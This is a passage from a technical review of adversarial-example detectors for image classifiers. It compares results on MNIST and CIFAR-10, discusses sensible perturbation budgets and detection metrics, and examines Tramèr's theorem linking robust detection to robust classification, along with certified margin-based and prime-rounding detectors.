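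Schott and colleagues reported strong robustness in all three norms, although their best L-infinity results came from a version that also thresholds the pixels. Later work confirmed that the method is strong on MNIST but found that it did not transfer easily to other datasets. Ju and Wagner (2020), in *E-ABS*, observed that it fails on more challenging datasets and had to modify it to get good results on photographs of house numbers and traffic signs. A small model can learn to draw almost any handwritten 3, but drawing almost any photograph of a dog is much harder, and comparing poor drawings is little help in choosing a label.

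### The same defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner tested several defences on both datasets, which allows a direct comparison. All distortions in the table are mean L2 distances.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an unprotected network | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| The same, spread evenly over every pixel value | 0.073 | 0.003 |
| Late principal components | Clear difference | No detectable difference |
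| Separate detection network | Distortion rises 13% | Distortion rises less than 5% |
| Kernel density | Distortion rises to 3.81 | 80% of adversarial images look more typical than their originals |
| Dropout uncertainty | Distortion rises to 3.68 | Distortion rises to 1.1 |

If the change to a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly over its pixels, each pixel would change by less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale, so a detector has a much smaller change to pick up than on MNIST.

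Kernel density shows the sharpest contrast. Carlini and Wagner think it did well on MNIST because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier. They cite earlier work in which a support vector machine that also compares images with stored examples resisted attacks on MNIST.

This explanation is plausible because similarity in pixels predicts a digit's class well on MNIST. Giving each test digit the label of the closest training digit, compared pixel by pixel, is right about 97% of the time. An altered 3 that has to resemble stored 8s must therefore change a good deal. The same method gets most CIFAR-10 images wrong, since two photographs of dogs may differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a dog and one of a lawn. On CIFAR-10 the resemblance exists only in the features that the network computes, and a tiny change to the pixels can move those features close to those of the wrong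 class. Carlini and Wagner did not test this explanation separately.

Dropout is the exception to the pattern, since it raised the distortion needed to evade it proportionally more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Evading dropout closely resembles a transfer attack, and Carlini and Wagner found that transfer on CIFAR-10 required about four times the distortion of an ordinary attack. MNIST results therefore do not overstate every defence, and a defence with a modest result on MNIST can do better on another dataset.

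### Which budgets make sense

A robustness claim is meaningful only if the budget is too small for the attacker to destroy or replace the digit. The table shows what an attacker can do on MNIST with different budgets.

| Budget | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.3 | Raise black to 0.3 and lower white to 0.7, which leaves the digit readable |
| L-infinity 0.5 | Turn every digit into the same uniform grey |
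| L2 2.05 | Fool an unprotected network with a typical targeted attack |
| L2 3.81 | Make changes that, in Carlini and Wagner's view, people begin to notice |
| L2 8.9 | In a typical case, replace the digit with a real one from another class |

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that the L2 budget of 8.9 at which one published detector is claimed to be robust exceeds the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace the image with a genuine digit of another class. The budget is also nearly large enough to erase the digit, since the ink in an average MNIST image has an L2 length of about 9. The distance to the nearest image of another class varies, so some images can be replaced at much smaller budgets and others only at larger ones.

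Tramèr's tests of adversarially trained classifiers help to identify a useful range of attack budgets. One classifier kept 94% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.25. Another, trained against L2 attacks, had 72% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.1 and 0% at 4.45. Claims of robustness at L2 budgets between about 1 and 3 are therefore hard to meet but not impossible.

The detector of Schöttle and colleagues predicts each pixel from its neighbours by adding half the value of each of the four direct neighbours and subtracting a quarter of the value of each diagonal one. Against PGD on the adversarially trained network, it flagged only 32% of images at an L-infinity budget of 0.35, but 85% at 0.4 and 99.9% at 0.5. When the network labelled the images that the detector let through, the combined system had an accuracy of at least 96% at every budget they tested.

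But in a uniform grey image, the prediction for each pixel is 4 × ½ × 0.5 − 4 × ¼ × 0.5 = 0.5, which is its true value. The prediction error is zero, except perhaps for small effects at the corners, so the detector would probably accept the image. The network would give the same label to all ten digits, so the accuracy at 0.5 should be close to 10%. PGD never found this image because it maximizes only the classifier's loss, without taking the detector into account.

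A sensible budget on MNIST may be far too large for another dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of detector on three datasets at an L2 budget of 0.5. One version wrongly rejected 8.5% of natural images on MNIST, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on ImageNet. To bring the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 down to about 16%, they had to reduce the budget to 0.05. A budget 20 times as large gave a similar rate on MNIST.

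Part of this gap comes from the classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate at 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%. A large difference between datasets can therefore reflect the distance between natural images and each classifier's decision boundaries, as well as the images themselves.

### When MNIST is a useful test

The main practical reason to use MNIST is that experiments on it need little computation. Carlini and Wagner could train 26 networks to study a single setting, and Schöttle and colleagues could run PGD at 50 budgets against two classifiers. On the same graphics processor, the faster detector by Zhang and colleagues took 0.02 seconds per digit and 0.19 seconds per ImageNet photograph. With less computation per experiment, researchers can run more restarts, adaptive attacks and checks for masked gradients.

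Some MNIST classifiers have also held up well under attack, so claims about detection can be measured against them. Failure on MNIST is informative too, because a detector that cannot recognise large changes on a plain black background will probably struggle with smaller changes to a cluttered photograph. This does not apply to some methods that need colour or large images to gather their statistics, and the dropout results show that a method may gain more on harder data.

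A defence's success on MNIST is less informative than its failure. Carlini and Wagner found that defences whose designers had evaluated them only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR-10. Some could not produce an accurate classifier, some could not detect even FGSM images, and the others were less robust to attack than the rest of the defences studied. They recommended CIFAR-10 as a reasonable test, followed by ImageNet as defences improved.

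Another weakness of MNIST for ranking detectors is that many now score close to the maximum against ordinary attacks. On one of the MNIST networks that Pu and colleagues used in 2025, their detector and two older ones all had AUCs above 0.999 against FGSM. On ImageNet, the three ranged from 0.962 to 0.981. Pu and colleagues say their detector's advantage is less apparent on MNIST because the scores are all so near 1. This is true for most of the attacks, but against JSMA their detector was clearly worse than the older ones on MNIST, so testing on MNIST could still reveal a weakness.

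Recent papers that use MNIST tend to treat it as the first of several datasets. Pu and colleagues tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but did not include an attack designed to evade their detector, so the harder images broadened the test without strengthening the attacker. Zhang and colleagues used the same three datasets in 2026 and did include such an attack. It fooled both the classifier and the detector in none of the CIFAR-10 trials and at most 2.8% of the ImageNet trials. Such a result on photographs is stronger evidence that a detector works than a perfect score on MNIST against attacks that ignore the detector.

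## Measuring detection and checking a claim against robust classification

Papers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, usually its accuracy or AUC. Either can be fairly high even if the detector stops few attacks.

A detector's accuracy depends on the share of adversarial images in the test. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, while one that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of natural images is 95% accurate.

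The AUC does not depend on the mix, but it can hide poor results at usable thresholds. *Learning to Verify*, which trains a second network to check the classifier's label, gives the AUC alongside true-positive rates at two usable thresholds. In the table, "L2 attack" means the one modelled on Carlini–Wagner:

| Dataset and attack | AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
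|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attack | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), L2 attack | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10, L2 attack | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% |

A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would catch 5% of the attacks. On SVHN, the trained verifier caught less than half that share, although its AUC of 0.715 suggests that it performs well above chance.

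### Rates at a usable threshold

Several better measures first fix the threshold so that the detector rejects, say, 5% of natural images, but they differ in what they count. Suppose an attacker attacks 1,000 digits that the classifier labels correctly. The attack fools the classifier on 800 of them, and the detector flags 720 of those.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 720 of 800 | 90% |
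| Bypass rate among successful attacks | 80 of 800 | 10% |
| Attack success at 5% false positives | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |

Bryniarski and colleagues measure attack success, which they write as SR@5 when the false-positive rate is 5%. An SR@5 of 94% might mean that the attack fooled the classifier on 94% of images and the detector flagged none of them, or that the attack fooled the classifier on every image and the detector flagged 6%.

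The bypass rate measures the detector alone and attack success measures the whole system, so one can fall while the other rises. In the ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues, an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 0.1 fooled the classifier on 14.1% of images. One of their detectors missed 12.6% of those, so the attack beat the system on 1.8% of all images. At a budget of 0.5, the attack fooled the classifier on 46.6% of images. The detector missed only 6% of those, but the attack still beat the system more often, on 2.8% of all images. A paper that reports the bypass rate should also report how often the attack fooled the classifier.

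### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of natural and adversarial images, but a working system may receive very few attacks. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that the detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 natural inputs, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

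In general, if r is the share of inputs that are adversarial, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate,

share of alarms that are real = rT / (rT + (1 − r)F)

Because natural inputs are so much more common, lowering F helps far more than raising T. Even a perfect true-positive rate would leave the share at about 2%, while a lower false-positive rate changes it a great deal:

| False-positive rate | Real alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
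|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Some papers report the F1-score, which combines this share with the true-positive rate. The detector in the example has an F1-score of 0.95 with equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs, but only 0.04 with one attack per 1,000 inputs.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the system handles rejected images. If it asks the user to write the digit again, 4,995 unnecessary requests may be tolerable. If a person has to examine each rejected image, they will look at about 54 images for every real attack. The attacker also controls the number of attacks, so a designer cannot treat the attack rate of one in 1,000 as fixed.

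### Robust accuracy with detection

All of these rates come from particular attacks, and averaging over attacks can hide weaknesses. Suppose a detector protects ten digits, and one attack gets past it on the first two and another on the next two. The detector stops each attack on eight of the ten digits, for an average of 80%, but an attacker who can use both attacks succeeds on four.

Tramèr defines robust accuracy with detection, which counts these failures together. The system is robust on a natural image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and if, for every change within the budget, it either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of natural images on which the system is robust. In the example, it is at most 60%.

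A detector cannot score well on this measure by rejecting everything, because rejecting a natural image counts as a failure. It also counts as a success when the classifier labels an altered image correctly without the detector's help. The measure's drawback is that a test with particular attacks gives only an upper bound on the score, because nobody can try every permitted change. Its main advantage is that researchers can compare it with the accuracy of robust classifiers, which they have studied more thoroughly.

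### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr made this comparison exact with a theorem he released in 2021 and published in 2022. If a detector and its classifier have a certain robust accuracy with detection at a budget of ε, it is possible to build a classifier without a reject option that has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The new classifier is also at least as accurate on natural images.

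The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it accepts x̂, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, pick a label at random.

Suppose images are points on a line, with a natural 3 at 0 and a natural 8 at 5. The system accepts everything from −0.5 to 0.5 as a "3" and everything from 4.5 to 5.5 as an "8", and rejects the rest. It is robust on both digits at a budget of 4, because no change of up to 4 makes the system accept an image with the wrong label. If an attacker moves the 3 to 1.8, the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from −0.2 to 3.8 and recovers the right label, because the system accepts only 3s in that range.

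#### The proof

Take a natural image x and suppose that the new classifier gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of it. There are three ways this can happen:

- **The original system accepted x̂ with the wrong label.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the original system is not robust on x.
- **The search found an accepted image x′ with the wrong label.** By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, or ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The original system is therefore not robust on x.
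- **The search found no accepted image.** The natural image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so the original system must reject x, which also counts as a failure.

If the new classifier fails on an input at ε/2, the original system also fails on that input at ε, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the original system's at ε.

#### The link to error-correcting codes

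The same factor of two appears in coding theory. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets anything else, such as 110, knows there was an error, so the code detects up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. If 000 was sent, this works for one error, since 010 is nearer to 000, but not for two, since 110 is nearer to 111. In Tramèr's construction, natural images correspond to valid messages, and the search for a nearby accepted image corresponds to error correction.

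#### The converse

The theorem also works in the other direction. The designer can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector by rejecting an input whenever any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label.

Suppose the classifier is robust on a natural 3, and an attacker moves the 3 by at most ε to an image that the detector accepts as an "8". Acceptance means that every image within ε/2 of the altered one is also labelled "8". Robustness means that every image within ε/2 of the natural one is labelled "3". The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so it would need both labels, which is impossible. (The L2 and L-infinity norms always provide such a halfway image. In L0 it may not exist, because half of three changed pixels is not a whole number.)

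This detector rejects every natural image on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on natural images can fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Both constructions require an exhaustive search. Even at an L-infinity distance of 0.15, each pixel of an MNIST image can take at least 39 of its 256 levels, which gives more than 10¹²⁰⁰ images to check. Gradient methods can search quickly but may miss the relevant image. Tramèr's result is therefore useful for checking claims about detectors but doesn't provide a practical way to build a classifier.

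### Checking published detectors

To use the theorem, Tramèr needed each detector's robust accuracy with detection, which few papers report. He derived a lower bound from figures that they do report. The system can fail on an image in three ways: the classifier mislabels the natural image, the detector rejects the natural image, or the detector misses an adversarial version of it. The share of images with at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the three rates:

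robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (classifier error + false-positive rate + false-negative rate)

The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. On MNIST, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5%. Subtracting these rates and a classifier error of about 1% from 100% gives a lower bound of 74% on robust accuracy. The true figure may be higher because some images may fail in more than one way.

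Tramèr compared each bound with the accuracy of the most robust classifier he knew of at half the budget. These are his results for MNIST:

| Detector | Norm and budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | L-infinity, 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |

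Ma and colleagues' detector measures local intrinsic dimensionality. If its result held for every attack, someone with unlimited computing power could use the detector to label 99% of digits correctly at an L2 budget of 2.1, while the best existing classifier labeled 72% correctly. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but their budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Tramèr concludes that these attacks were probably far from the strongest possible.

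Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 12 implied a classifier better than the best available at the time. The margin was 74 percentage points for Raghuram and colleagues' detector on MNIST, but only two points for one ImageNet detector (7% against 5%). Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of them but not all.

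The check can show that a claim is suspiciously strong, but passing it doesn't confirm the claim, and the detector may still be weak. "The Odds are Odd", the statistical test by Roth and colleagues, passed with a figure of 66% against the best classifier's 79%, although Tramèr and others had already defeated it in 2020. The extra-class detector by Grosse and colleagues let through every image in Carlini and Wagner's attack, yet the MNIST figure for their paper is only four points above the best classifier's.

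### How far the argument reaches

The weakest step is comparing an inefficient classifier with existing efficient ones. If unlimited computation made robust classification much easier, an excellent detector would be less surprising.

Tramèr gives reasons to doubt that extra computation would help build a robust classifier. The construction turns a trained detector into a classifier without further training images, and evidence suggests that a shortage of data, not of computation, limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already produce a network that labels every attacked training image correctly but does much worse on new ones. The construction also uses its extra computation only when it labels an image, whereas a designer with unlimited computation could use it in training too. Researchers have devised artificial problems that have robust classifiers but no efficient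 ones. Tramèr doubts that natural images are like this, because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, but he accepts that the general question is open.

Certified methods, which prove their robustness instead of measuring it with attacks, give some support for the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier has a robust accuracy of 39% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The fit is good, but these are only two pairs of results on one dataset. Tramèr also considers his theorem less meaningful here because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. With it, a designer could prove a classifier's robustness on an image by checking every point within the budget.

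A designer could also object that they never claimed to stop every attack. Most of the 14 papers reported results for fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated these results as estimates of the worst case. If so, the original measurements may still be accurate for those attacks, but a 99% detection rate against them does not measure robustness at that perturbation budget.

The theorem concerns whether an accepted, mislabelled image exists within the budget, even if nobody could find it. It cannot test the weaker claims that such images are hard to find or that an attacker needs a secret key to find them. The proof also does not cover a patch whose size is measured by the number of adjacent pixels it changes, because this measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

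### A certificate from the classifier's margin

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published detectors with a proof. The proof uses the margin, which is the largest logit minus the second largest, and the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the logits can change as the image changes. If an image changes by an L2 distance of d, the ten logits together change by at most L × d.

The gap between any two logits can change by at most √2 times as much. Suppose an attack within a budget of ε turns an image labelled "3", with margin m(x), into one labelled "8", with margin m(x̂). The gap between these two logits has to close and then open the other way, so

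m(x) + m(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε

The detector cannot compute m(x), because it does not receive the natural image, but a margin is never negative. Every successful adversarial example within the budget therefore has a margin of at most √2·L·ε, and a detector that rejects all inputs with margins up to that limit will catch every one. An image with logits of 8 for "3" and 5 for "8" has a margin of 3. If L is 10, the detector accepts this image at a budget of 0.1, where the limit is 1.4, and rejects it at a budget of 0.3, where the limit is 4.2.

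This guarantee covers every attack within the L2 budget, including attacks by someone with perfect knowledge. It requires a value of L that holds for the whole network, and ordinary networks don't come with one. Zhang and colleagues tested the full guarantee on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network designed to keep L at or below 1. The detector wrongly rejected 10.5% of natural images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

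They report that an older rule, which rejects an input if its certified radius is smaller than ε, rejected 59% of natural images at ε = 0.3. But they define the certified radius as the margin divided by √2·L, which makes the two rules identical. The difference must come from how each test calculated the radius or the constant L, so it is not evidence of a better detection rule.

#### What happens on MNIST

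The MNIST network has no usable overall value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each input. The detector attacks the input itself, using ten steps and staying within ε, to produce a nearby copy. It then compares the margin m of the input with m′, the lead of the same label on the copy, which is negative if the label has changed. The estimate is

L′ = (m − m′) / (√2 · ε)

and the simpler of their two detectors rejects the input if m + m′ ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting L′ into the right-hand side gives m − m′, so the rule becomes m + m′ ≤ m − m′, or m′ ≤ 0. In other words, the detector rejects an input exactly when its own ten-step attack can remove the label's lead within ε.

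The detection rate is perfect because a successful adversarial example lies within ε of its natural original, which has a different label, so a perfect search would always find a label change. False alarms occur because the detector also rejects every natural digit that the ten-step search could turn into an adversarial example. With a deeper MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 7.5% at a budget of 1.0, compared with 17% for the original LeNet-5.

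The table shows the LeNet-5 results for this detector. The last column applies Tramèr's bound without subtracting the classifier's own errors, and takes the perfect detection of BIM images as the worst case.

| L2 budget | BIM images rejected | Natural digits rejected | BIM images with a certified rejection | Implied robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.5% | 92% | 99.5% |
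| 0.5 | 100% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 17% | 97% | 83% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 47% | 98% | 53% |

These claims are much more modest than the 99% implied for Ma and colleagues at a budget of 4.2. They cover only L2 changes, and the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST allows changes with a much larger L2 norm. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to L-infinity on CIFAR-10, it detected every attack at a budget of 2/255 but also rejected 90.5% of natural images.

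Tramèr's converse suggests that a detector needs to search only to a distance of 1.0 to protect against changes of up to 2.0. At that distance, the detector rejected 17% of natural digits, compared with 47% when it searched to 2.0. If the search were perfect, no change of up to 2.0 could get any of the other digits accepted with a wrong label. However, an attacker might succeed by starting from one of the rejected 17%, and searching to 2.0 would catch that too.

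#### What the certified share means

A rejection counts as certified if L′ is at least as large as the value needed to link the adversarial image to its natural original. Checking this requires the original, which an evaluator has but a deployed detector doesn't, so individual rejections can't be certified in deployment. The certified share is also measured only on the images that one attack produced, and other adversarial images near the same digit may not qualify.

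The share of images with a certified rejection can therefore change with the attack. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, 76.4% of BIM images had a certified rejection, but only 9% of the images from Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack did, although the detector still rejected all of them. A more thorough estimate of L′ raised the 9% to 98%. On MNIST, the same improvement raised the share for BIM images to between 99.5% and 100% and added at most 2.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate. The shares before the improvement are less certain, because one table lists 80% for the second detector at a budget of 1.0 and another lists 98%.

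To evade the detector, an attacker needs a mislabelled image from which the ten-step search fails to find a way back. The adaptive attack maximizes the wrong label's margin, which should make the search harder. A stronger attack might include the search in its objective and look for images where the gradients point it in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues report adaptive tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not for MNIST, where the 100% detection rate was measured against ordinary attacks.

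### Rounding pixels to prime numbers

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. Its detector compares an image's neighbours in the space of features that a network computes with its neighbours in a space where every pixel value is rounded to a prime number.

To round a pixel, the detector multiplies its value by a power of ten, drops the fraction and moves to the prime just below or just above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With a multiplier of 100, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. Raising the pixel to 0.385 doesn't change the result, because the detector drops the extra fraction.

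Kaul and colleagues state that a change no larger than the distance to the nearest prime, here 0.01, never affects the result, but this rule has exceptions. Lowering the pixel from 0.38 to 0.375 gives 37, which is already prime and presumably stays unchanged. If the secret bit is set to round up, the result drops from 0.41 to 0.37.

The rounding is also very fine. With a multiplier of 10,000, which the paper uses to illustrate typical values, neighbouring primes are never more than 36 apart, so rounding moves a pixel by less than 0.0036. A change of 0.3 would pass through almost intact. The copy is nearly the same as the original image, so the detector may be comparing features with ordinary pixels more than exploiting any property of primes.

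#### What the theorems prove

The comparison between the two spaces uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the points in two sets so that the distances within one set match those within the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. Kaul and colleagues prove an upper limit on the mismatch for natural images and a lower limit for images altered within an L-infinity budget. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, a threshold between them separates the two kinds of image with high probability.

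The theorems do not show that this happens for any particular dataset. The guaranteed gap is defined as the larger of zero and the difference between the limits, so it can be zero, and the promise about detection applies only when it isn't. For ten neighbours, the limits are

natural images: mismatch ≤ 3.6 · S²

altered images: mismatch ≥ 0.5 · (γ − D)², if γ is larger than D

Here S is the sum of the limits on how far a natural image's neighbours lie from it in the two spaces. For an altered image, γ is the gap in distance between the nearer five neighbours and the farther five in the feature space, and D is the width of the neighbourhood in the prime space. For the second limit to exceed the first, γ − D must be more than 2.7 times S, so the altered image's neighbours would have to fall into two widely separated groups. Kaul and colleagues measured a γ of 3.567 in an illustration, but that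 number alone is not enough to tell whether the condition holds.

The proofs also assume a particular relationship between changes in the pixels and changes in the features, and they cover only an image's nearest neighbours. The detector in the experiments passes six measurements to a support vector machine, and three of them compare the image with points spread across the whole dataset. The theorems' guarantee for a simple threshold therefore does not apply to this detector's detection rates.

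On CIFAR-10, this detector was 97.9% accurate against AutoAttack and 85.7% accurate against images altered by blurring. Adaptive attacks reduced detection to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. If the 84% figure is accuracy on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 32%, and Tramèr's bound gives 68% before subtracting the classifier's own errors.

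Kaul and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but the attacker did not know the secret bits. If the bits stay fixed, they are parameters of the detector, so this is a limited-knowledge test. The results do not show how the detector would perform if the attacker obtained the bits.
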